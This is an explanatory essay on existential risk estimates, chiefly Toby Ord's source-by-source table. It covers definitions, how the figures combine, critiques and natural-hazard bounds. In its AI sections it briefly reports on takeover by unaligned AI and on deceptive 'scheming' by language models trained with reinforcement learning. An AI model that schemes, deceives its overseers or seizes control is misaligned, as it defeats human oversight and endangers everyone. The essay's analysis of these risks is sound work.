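# Estimates of existential risk by source, and the proposal for a long reflection

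## What the estimates measure

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate this risk for some decades. The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), who in *The Precipice* puts the risk at around 1 in 6 for this century, compared with a best guess of around 1 in 100 for the twentieth. Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, have also proposed a "long reflection", a long period in which humanity, once out of danger, would work out what is valuable before doing anything it cannot undo, such as settling other star systems.

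Both the risk estimates and the proposal for a long reflection depend on a few definitions, which people often omit when they repeat the estimates.

### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest form of existential catastrophe. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone, for example, would end humanity's prospects. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is permanently terrible. Greaves's example is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take control of the whole world for good. All three are existential because humanity cannot recover from them,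 or as Ord puts it, humanity gets "locked into a bad set of futures".

Extinction risk, the probability that the human species dies out, is therefore one part of existential risk and cannot exceed it. Greaves counts only premature extinction, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway. She also does not consider it a catastrophe if other beings merely replace *Homo sapiens*, provided they have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Ord has a similar view. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible), quotes him as extending the word "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

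The slippery word in the definition is "potential". Suppose it meant the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which has around a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible there, and yet the takeover looks like exactly the sort of event the concept is for. Her remedy is to use expected value, the average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

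E(now) − E(given C) > α × [E(now) − E(given immediate extinction)]

where α is some large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. To see how the test works, score immediate extinction as 0 and the future as people now expect it as 100. If the dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of regaining that future and is otherwise worth nothing, expected value drops from 100 to 1, and the takeover qualifies on either threshold.

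On this reading the term is partly a value judgement. Two forecasters could agree about everything that would happen under some future world government and still disagree about whether it was a dystopia in the required sense. Greaves notes that some people do not even accept that human extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because of what humans do to other species. The vagueness also makes it hard to write a forecasting question with a clear answer. Jhrosenberg, a researcher on one such forecasting project, recalled in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, on the same forum, that his team had wanted to stay close to Ord's definition. After interviewing experts, they still struggled to find satisfactory criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia", and struggled more with the destruction of long-term potential.

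A global catastrophe is a much lower bar, since it kills a large share of humanity but need not end its prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the main forecasting tournament on these questions, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, about 800 million people today, and asked about extinction separately.

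An event can be far worse than anything in living memory and still not count as an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which offered an early and influential definition, gives a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as examples of disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. A collapse of civilisation qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible, according to the forum's reference article *Existential catastrophe*.

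Ord estimates a 10–50% chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He warns readers not to treat this as the chance that humanity would have ended. To get that figure, one has to multiply his estimate by the chance that such a war would end humanity or civilisation, an outcome he calls far from certain. With 30% for the war and an illustrative 5% for the second step, the product is 1.5%.

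Public discussion of "1 in 6" tends to misstate what the figure measures. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century*, an article from The Conversation that Phys.org republished, correctly attaches the number to "existential catastrophe" in its opening paragraph. But its headline refers to extinction, and it later treats the rows of Ord's table, including climate change, as chances of extinction. Other retellings present the figure as the chance that civilisation ends, which leaves out the dystopias. Treating the figure as extinction risk overstates that risk, but the table doesn't show by how much, because Ord sorts the risk by source (asteroids, nuclear war and so on) and not by outcome. Ord's own comparison between centuries is also slightly inexact, because his 1 in 100 for the twentieth century covers extinction and unrecoverable collapse, while his 1 in 6 for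 this one covers existential risk as a whole.

### A probability for something that can happen only once

Estimates of existential risk cannot be checked against observed frequencies, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened and there would be no second trial if one did. A die can be rolled many times to see how often a three comes up. Tomorrow's weather happens only once, but one can test whether a forecaster is well calibrated by collecting all the days on which they gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain and checking whether it rained on about a sixth of them.

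The published figures are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6 is about as confident that it will happen as that the next roll of a die will be a three. Evidence informs these beliefs, in some cases quite directly. The scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, whose work the article from The Conversation cites, used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate how often an asteroid big enough to cause extinction hits the Earth. No comparable record exists for artificial intelligence or an engineered pandemic, so people estimating those risks have to rely on argument and analogy.

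A credence depends on what a person knows, so new evidence can change it even when the world has not changed. Shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told an adviser that the probability of nuclear war had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, said 10 percent. Ord, writing decades later, thinks they were somewhat too pessimistic, given what they knew. But they did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, that Khrushchev had weak control over his own troops, or that on one Soviet submarine a single officer's refusal had stopped the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Once Ord takes these later revelations into account, his estimate roughly matches theirs.

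Credence differs from two related ideas that Greaves sets out. Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. Objective chance is a feature of the world, like the one-half chance of heads on a fair coin, and Greaves allows that the best theories of political behaviour might include an objective chance of war in 1962. Ord offers his own best guess. How much weight it deserves depends on how close it comes to what the evidence supports, and informed people disagree a great deal about that.

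A data scientist writing in The Conversation complains that most of the numbers are subjective starting points which hardly any relevant observation has corrected, and suggests reading them as a ranking of which outcomes are more likely. The complaint is fair, but a ranking loses too much information. Ranks can't be added up to get a total risk, and a person who assigns 1 in 10 to one risk and 1 in 1,000 to another is saying that the first is a hundred times as likely, which is a definite claim that others can dispute.

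A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), by the forum writer MichaelA, points out that there are too few events, most of them improbable and far off, to test Ord's calibration on them. One could test his calibration on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

Ord gives numbers despite their imprecision. He argues that a phrase like "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent, and so adds more confusion than clarity. Elsewhere in *The Precipice* he writes that he would "love to be pinned down", so that other people can see what he thinks and improve on it.

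### Over what period

In his first chapter, Ord gives the 1 in 6 estimate for "this century", which ends in 2100. His table of risks, as MichaelA reports, covers the next 100 years, which for a book published in 2020 end in 2120. Such mismatches are worse between authors. The closest thing to a comparable set of estimates that MichaelA could find was an informal survey from 2008, which covered extinction and lesser disasters before 2100, whereas Ord's table covers existential catastrophe before 2120.

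Some sources quote risk per year instead, and the conversion is short. Let the annual risk be a, the same in every year that humanity reaches. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − a, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − a)^100. The risk over the century is whatever remains:

century risk = 1 − (1 − a)^100

A constant annual risk of 0.1% gives a risk over a century of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts catastrophes in years that humanity would not have reached. The difference is small when the annual risk is low, but at 1% a year the formula gives 63% while multiplication gives 100%.

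By the same formula, a risk of 1 in 6 over 100 years implies an annual risk of about 0.18%. Over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100, that annual risk adds up to 13.6%, a little less than 1 in 7. The choice of end date can therefore shift the headline figure, but by far less than forecasters disagree with one another. The formula spreads the risk evenly across the years only for convenience. Whether the period ends in 2100 or 2120 makes almost no difference if most of the danger falls in the next few decades, and makes more if the danger grows with each new technology.

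### What people will do about it

An estimate also needs an assumption about how humanity will respond. Forecasts of future dangers often assume business as usual, meaning that concern and spending stay at today's levels. Ord's 1 in 6 instead allows for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow, and he writes that his figures would have been substantially higher under business as usual. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before the trigger is pulled. This implies a risk of roughly 1 in 3 under business as usual.

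The 1 in 6 is thus in part a forecast about politics. Write q for the probability of a strong response, r₁ for the risk if it comes and r₂ for the risk if it does not. The overall risk is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

If r₂, the risk without a strong response, is 1 in 3, and a strong response has a two-thirds chance of happening and would cut the risk to 1 in 12 (both values are invented for illustration), the total risk is 1/18 + 1/9, or 1 in 6. A reader who accepted everything Ord writes about the science of viruses and nuclear weapons, but had no faith in governments to respond, could reach a figure close to 1 in 3. Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard would want to know the gap between r₁ and r₂, which the total alone doesn't show.

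### Where the long reflection comes in

In the same book, Ord sets out a three-stage strategy for dealing with the risk, quoted at length in the forum post *What is existential security*. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then holds the long reflection, and only after that sets about achieving its potential. Security comes first because a long reflection that began today would probably never finish if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century. At that rate, which Ord calls unsustainable, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Reflection comes before humanity tries to achieve its potential because, under the definition of existential catastrophe, a future that locks in the wrong values can count as one, even if everyone survives and the people who chose it meant well.

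## Toby Ord's table of estimates

Ord's 1 in 6 is the bottom line of a table in the sixth chapter of *The Precipice*, which has a separate row for each source of risk. Every row holds his best guess at the chance that the source will cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years after the book came out. Michael Aird, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as MichaelA, copied all of them into a public database of such estimates:

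| Source | Chance in the next 100 years | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
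| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| **All anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17** |

The subtotal for natural risk covers only asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions. Ord excludes "naturally" arising pandemics because human activity now affects how they start and how far they spread.

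Ord explained how to read the table's rows in *#72* (2020), a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when a deflection mission or a food stockpile could still help. The climate row therefore includes a collapse centuries from now if this century's emissions make it unavoidable.

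Ord also said that he uses the table to keep his own judgement separate from the science. Astronomers can calculate how often a rock ten kilometres across hits the Earth. To turn that into a probability of existential catastrophe, Ord had to guess whether anyone could deflect the rock and whether enough people could survive on stored food. He thinks readers can accept the evidence in the book without accepting his numbers.

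Four volunteers spent seven weeks looking for faults in the chapter. In *A critique of The Precipice*, they concluded that Ord had reached his figures through plausibility judgements, informed by his intuitions, general knowledge and consultation of experts. They couldn't agree on whether such numbers are better than none.

### From the rows to 1 in 6

Adding up the rows gives 19.0%. Simple addition is slightly too high if two hazards could each have been enough to end humanity's prospects, because it counts those cases twice. If the risks are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one and subtract the result from 1:

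1 − (0.9 × 0.9667² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) = 1 − 0.8215 = 17.8%

Ord's estimates imply that the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is 0.9 for AI, 0.9667 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, 0.98 for "other" risks, 0.999 each for nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage, and 0.9999 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Multiplying these chances gives about 0.82, so the total risk is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Adding the individual risks instead gives 1 in 5.3. Asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to affect either total at this precision.

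The risks may well not be independent. A world that handled AI recklessly would probably handle biotechnology recklessly too, so the dangers would tend to overlap by falling in the same possible futures. The total would be 10%, the largest single estimate, if the risks overlapped as much as possible, and 19% if they didn't overlap at all. Assumptions about how the risks are connected therefore change the total by less than a factor of two, so most of the disagreement has to be about the individual estimates.

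The total risk depends mostly on a few of the estimates. AI accounts for 53% of their sum, and AI, engineered pandemics, "unforeseen" and "other" together account for 98%. The remaining seven rows, which include nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 1 in 300. Dividing the AI estimate by 3, to 1 in 30, would lower the total from 17.8% to 11.8%, or about 1 in 8. Tripling it to 3 in 10 would raise the total to 36%, more than 1 in 3. Tripling the estimate for nuclear war would raise the total only to 18.0%.

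The imbalance matters because Ord wants people to use the table to set priorities. He proposes that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its spending among them in proportion to their share of the total risk. On his figures, AI would get about 53% of the budget and nuclear war about 0.5%. Dividing his AI estimate by 3 would lower AI's share to 27%, and multiplying it by 3 would raise the share to 77%. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord states the rule without proof, and that the rule's apparent source offers it only as a conjecture. The critique also doubts that people are equally ignorant about how to reduce each risk, since scientists understand biological threats fairly well and the remaining work is mostly engineering and policy, while nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

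Some dangers, such as war between the great powers, have no row in the table because they act by increasing the other risks. Ord guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the century would disappear if people could be sure that the great powers would not go to war. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate for nuclear war. Most of the danger must therefore come from war increasing the larger risks in the table, for example by driving governments to build biological weapons or rush the development of AI.

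### How uncertain the figures are

Ord's estimates allow for a serious effort to reduce the risks, chiefly those from AI and engineered pandemics, and this roughly halves his total. He expects near misses that nobody can ignore as both technologies mature, and he thinks the case for caution can persuade people well outside the small community where it began. He hasn't published a business-as-usual figure for each row, but the seven small rows add up to so little that nearly all of the extra risk must come from the four large ones. He prefers the estimate that includes a response partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that efforts stay at today's level, or that they keep growing at today's rate.

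Ord warns in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that the factor was only 3, and jokingly suggested 10 to 50. He argues that someone can study existential risk for a decade, write a book about it, and still not know the risk's order of magnitude. He grants that the uncertainty varies by row, since asteroid estimates are based on decent models. It is also lopsided, because an estimate of 10% could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

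A commenter under Aird's post suggested a more modest reading, that the factor of 3 comes from rounding. If Ord rounds to the nearest power of ten, then 1 in 1,000 stands for anything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, because the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is the square root of ten, about 3.2. This fits the smaller estimates in the table, but not 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, which aren't powers of ten. Rounding could also leave an error of up to that size even if Ord's unrounded guess were perfect, and any error in the guess itself would add to the uncertainty.

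In the interview, Ord says he imagines the probability that a far better informed person would assign to an AI catastrophe. He doesn't know what it is, so he spreads his belief over a broad range of values and reports the average. His estimate could therefore be too low or too high. For example, if he thought 19% and 1% equally likely (invented values), he would report 10%, and better evidence would then either nearly double his figure or cut it to a tenth.

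If 10% is an average of this sort, there is at most a 1 in 3 chance that the better informed figure is 30% or higher, since otherwise the average would exceed 10%. But the better informed figure could easily be far below 3%, as long as a few high possible values keep the average at 10%. So in the AI row, a factor of 3 is a reasonable allowance for the figure being too low, but Aird is right that it is too small an allowance for the figure being too high. Ord says that a small amount of new evidence could change the big, uncertain figures most.

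### What "unaligned AI" covers

Aird also objects that he can't tell which catastrophes the largest row, the one for AI, includes. An AI system might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try and make a disastrous mistake. It might faithfully serve operators who are malicious or hungry for power. It might give people what they believe they value, although they would have wanted something else after more thought. Or it might have no aims of its own and still do damage as a side effect, for instance by destabilising the strategies of nuclear powers.

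Most of Ord's discussion of AI in the book concerns a system that seizes control of the future, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power to AI, and deliberate misuse. The total needs no correction if his 1 in 10 covers all of these, or if he considers whatever he left out negligible. Aird notes that a negligible risk would have to be very small, since the table has a row for one in a billion. If Ord left out something substantial, the total is too low. For example, an additional 5% for misuse would raise it from 17.8% to 22%.

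In the interview, Ord split the 10% into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to remain in charge of its future. The estimate therefore describes losing control to AI. A dictator who controlled the AI and used it to rule the world permanently doesn't obviously fall under it, though he might come under the dystopias that Ord puts in the "other" row. Nor is the 10% an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Ord said that he was not claiming AI as an extinction risk, since a system that went badly wrong might have reasons to keep humans around.

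An AI that gives people what they currently believe they value is the hardest case to place in the table. Humanity would seem to be in charge, and everyone might have acted in good faith, but the outcome could still fall far short of what people would have chosen with more time. A long reflection is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, which no row in the table clearly includes.

### "Unforeseen" and "other" risks

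Two of the four large estimates are not based on a model. The estimate for unforeseen risks drew the sharpest complaint. *Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020), a critical review from the legal advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, argues that the odds of a wholly unforeseen catastrophe are unknowable by definition, which makes Ord's total of 1 in 6 "not even wrong".

This is a fair objection to treating the number as a measurement, but Ord offers it as a credence. Anyone who wants a total needs a figure in that row, because leaving it blank amounts to entering zero, which would mean being certain that nobody has missed a risk.

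In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the following hundred years. The list would not have included nuclear weapons, because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. It would also have left out engineered pandemics, since genetic engineering dates from the 1960s, and AI, which scientists began to discuss seriously in the 1950s. The scientists of 1930 would therefore have missed almost everything that now dominates Ord's table. He concludes that the dangers people can currently see are unlikely to be nearly all of them. His estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is a little over a sixth of the sum of the risks in his table.

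Taken at face value, the example supports a much larger share than that. When Wiblin asked about this row, Ord admitted that he was less able to explain why it isn't higher. Three reasons came up in the conversation. A technology that nobody has yet thought of would have to be invented and become dangerous within a hundred years, which is a short time. (AI had been under discussion for about seventy years when Ord wrote.) Ord also sees a decent chance that humanity will start to take existential risk seriously, which would lower the risk from every source, including those nobody has named. And Wiblin suggested that computing, the life sciences and physics already have rows, so a new danger would have to come from somewhere else. This reason is the weakest, because an unforeseen danger could easily come from an unexpected area of biology or physics.

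Koehler objected that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about whatever they know least about, and that this worry would have no limit. Ord agreed that a risk needs some positive argument behind it before uncertainty counts for much. He has such arguments for AI, but for unforeseen risks he has only the record of people discovering new dangers. That record is good evidence that the list of risks is incomplete, but much weaker evidence about how deadly the missing ones are, since none of the dangers discovered after 1930 has yet caused an existential catastrophe.

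According to Aird, the row for other anthropogenic risks covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that spacecraft bring back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. The table gives them a combined risk of 1 in 50, with no separate estimates. If all five were equally likely, each would have a risk of about 1 in 250, four times the figure for nuclear war, so at least one must be that high or higher. Aird guesses that dystopia and nanotechnology account for most of the total. The size of both catch-all rows relative to the others surprised him, though he didn't feel strongly that they were wrong.

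Ord's estimate for the vague category "unforeseen" is 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, and his estimate for "other" is 20 times as high. This is partly because nuclear war is one hazard, while "unforeseen" covers every hazard that nobody has thought of. The definition of existential catastrophe also keeps the estimate for nuclear war low, however likely the war itself may be, because it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Under the same definition, a dystopia counts only if it is permanent.

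Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be higher for risks with less precedent. Ord agreed and attributed this to a lack of data. A long record can lower an estimate by showing that a hazard rarely leads to the worst outcome, and new hazards have no such record. This is a good reason to be less confident that a new risk is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. A critic could reasonably suspect that some estimates for new risks would fall with better evidence, as the asteroid estimate did once astronomers had mapped the sky.

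Deleting the unforeseen row would lower the total from 17.8% to 15.0%, and deleting "other" as well would lower it to 13.3%. Neither changes the general picture much. The two rows matter more to people who reject the figures for AI and engineered pandemics, as James Fodor does in his *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020). With both of those figures set to zero, the table still totals 5.6%, or about 1 in 18, and nearly all of that comes from the unforeseen and "other" rows, which have the least support.

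### Ord's revision of 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the most extreme warming had come to look less likely, and that nuclear risk had risen, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI he found many changes but no clear overall direction. Covid, for example, had exposed weak institutions but had also shown that scientists could produce a vaccine within a year. AI companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

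Ord distinguished between risks that had changed and risks that people had come to understand better. Efforts to cut emissions have kept them lower than they would otherwise have been, which reduced that part of the climate risk. Climate scientists also narrowed their estimate of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, but this changed only the estimated risk, not the underlying danger.

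Ord gave no new numbers. The old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he said that none of the risks had changed enough to matter at that scale. This is consistent, but it means the table is too coarse to track smaller changes. The risk from nuclear war could triple and still round to 1 in 1,000. An AI figure of 1 in 10, rounded the same way, could represent a risk from about 3% to 32%, which would put the total between 12% and 38%. He also didn't revisit the rows for "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which make up 28% of the sum.

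His view of AI has changed since then. In the 2024 talk, he thought it was very important that language models were not inherently agents, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book, because the scenario he had focused on involves an AI with its own goals. By November 2025, according to the episode summary in Metacast's *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), he was describing goal-seeking and even deceptive "scheming" in language models, which he attributed to reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. This removes much of the reassurance he had drawn from the shift to language models, and on its own it would raise the AI estimate.

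## Natural hazards and the record of human survival

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risk rests on much better evidence than his estimates for new technologies. Some of that evidence comes from studying individual hazards, but the most general evidence is that humans have survived every natural hazard for about 200,000 years. This record also covers undiscovered dangers, which matters because the list of known hazards is so recent. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and that he sees no particular sign that the list is nearly complete.

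### What survival so far rules out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction was p in each of them, the chance of surviving them all was (1 − p)^2000. At a risk of 1% a century, that chance is about 1 in 540 million, so the risk was almost certainly lower. To get an upper bound, one picks a chance of survival low enough to be surprising, such as 5%, and solves for p:

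(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

The bound is therefore about 0.15% a century, or 1 in 670. At any higher risk, humans would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of surviving this long. The probability that the risk is below the bound also depends on how plausible each level of risk was to begin with, so it is not necessarily 95%. The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. Human survival is poor evidence for choosing between a risk of 1 in 10,000 a century and one of 1 in a million, because humans would have had an 82% chance of surviving at the first and a 99.8% chance at the second.

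Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made a more careful estimate of how high the natural extinction rate could be. They assumed a constant rate of μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of organism fairly well. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). This is also the likelihood of μ, meaning how probable humanity's observed survival would be at that rate. They compared each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival was nearly certain. They ruled out rates that made survival less than a tenth as likely as the baseline did with "modest confidence", and less than a millionth as likely with "near certainty". If the rate varied over time, the same method puts a bound on its average.

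The result depends on when one starts counting. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, while some from Morocco are about 315,000 years old but may have a more primitive skull. One could also start from the split with the Neanderthals, or from the origin of the genus *Homo*. The annual bounds, converted to risk per century, are:

| Starting point | Years of survival | Upper bound, modest confidence | Upper bound, near certainty |
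|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

Homo sapiens has survived for about 200,000 years, which suggests that the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Based on the longer survival of the genus Homo, the annual probability is likely below 1 in 870,000.

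The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is compatible with a risk more than ten times Ord's 1 in 10,000. Only the two-million-year record of *Homo* brings the upper bound close to his figure, and using it means treating the survival of *Homo erectus* as evidence about modern humans. That is debatable, since several species of *Homo* died out and this record follows only the lineage that survived.

Counting extinct species gives a similar answer, however. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 a century. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals works out at about 1 in 5,600 a century, and most of the others are several times lower. Humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, so perhaps only a mass extinction could kill them all.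 Five major ones have occurred in 541 million years, or about one every million centuries. Ord's figure is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which of these records is most relevant.

### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Nobody can observe their own extinction, so a long record of survival can make the risk look lower than it is. Suppose thousands of planets had humans on them and most of those populations died out early. The people on the remaining planets would all see an unbroken record and conclude that the risk was low. This is an observer selection effect, in which evidence is misleading because only some outcomes leave anyone to see it.

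To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to their model in which a new species must acquire what it needs to study its own past, such as language, writing or science. They then recalculated the likelihoods for species that do so before dying out. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the modest bound for the 200,000-year record rises only from 1 in 870 a century to about 1 in 530, and the near-certain bound rises by about a fifth.

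The correction stays small because, when the risk is high, the few species that develop science do so unusually early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would need a million years, on average, to develop science. The few that succeed would have taken only about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than human scientists have found.

In the interview with Ord, Koehler pointed out that a much younger species might not have had time to become clever enough to ask the question. In the extreme case, where science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, whatever the risk, and could learn nothing about the risk from its survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this case. If natural hazards wiped out humanity once every 10,000 years on average, the odds against lasting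 200,000 years would be worse than 200 million to one. They think it would be extremely overconfident to give even longer odds against science arriving early. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

This makes a fixed timetable hard to believe, although the people who made early art were still a long way from being able to date fossils. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some theories of how to reason about observer selection could be a problem for claims in his book. The comparison with other mammals is useful here because the extinction of another mammal a few million years ago would have had little effect on whether humans developed science.

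### Asteroids and comets

Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years, according to estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The main danger to people who survive far from the impact is the dust and other particles that rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash them out. These particles darken and cool the planet, which shortens the growing season for crops.

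People can search for asteroids before they strike, which they can't do with most hazards. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km, about 95% of the estimated total, with about 50 still to find. It also lists 11,373 larger than 140 m, with about 14,000 still to find. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts the share found at more than 95% for asteroids over 1 km and about 40% for those between 140 m and 1 km.

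*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes that no known near-Earth asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the planet. Nearly all of the remaining risk therefore comes from undiscovered asteroids. In an average century, the chance of an impact by an asteroid of 1 km or more is about 1 in 5,000. If the 5% of these asteroids still undiscovered are as likely to hit as the rest, the chance over the next century is about 1 in 90,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for asteroids and comets together therefore implies that at most about one in eleven such impacts would cause an existential catastrophe. That share seems, if anything, too high, since some researchers doubt that a 1 km asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe.

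Ord estimates that asteroids over 10 km across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, pose an average risk of 1 in 1.5 million per century. Astronomers think they have found all four in near-Earth orbits, which lowers the estimated risk for the next century to 1 in 150 million or less.

Astronomers have made much less progress with comets. Comets hit the Earth far less often than asteroids overall, but Ord says that 10 km comets and 10 km asteroids are about equally likely to hit. Comets also tend to arrive faster, and many come straight in from the outer solar system, which leaves little time to find them. If every 10 km comet that hit the Earth were an existential catastrophe, they would account for about two-thirds of Ord's 1 in a million estimate. We also couldn't do much to deflect one. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft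 into it, but a body ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, and Ord found that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on the largest ones.

Most current work is on smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects, three of which hit the Earth, and estimated that an asteroid over 140 m hits about once every 11,000 years, a chance of just under 1% a century. One fewer hit in the simulation would have lowered that chance by a third. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) predicts that the ten-year survey at the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile will find about 72% of near-Earth objects of this size. NASA also plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027, aiming to catalogue more than 90% of them within a decade, according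 to Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026). These surveys could save many lives, but they will barely change the estimate of existential risk, because astronomers have already found nearly all the asteroids that could threaten humanity as a whole.

### Supervolcanoes

Ord estimates the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000, the same as his total for natural risks, so supervolcanoes make up almost all of that total. A supervolcanic eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The frequency of these eruptions is much less certain than that of asteroid impacts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000 years, about 65 times as often. Ord's figure of a 1 in 200 chance of an eruption per century is close to the higher frequency.

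At that frequency, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen such eruptions. By the same method as before, surviving twelve rules out a chance of extinction above about 22% per eruption. The genus *Homo* would have lived through nearly 120 in its two million years, which lowers the limit to about 2.5%. Ord's two figures together imply that an eruption has a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe, just below this limit.

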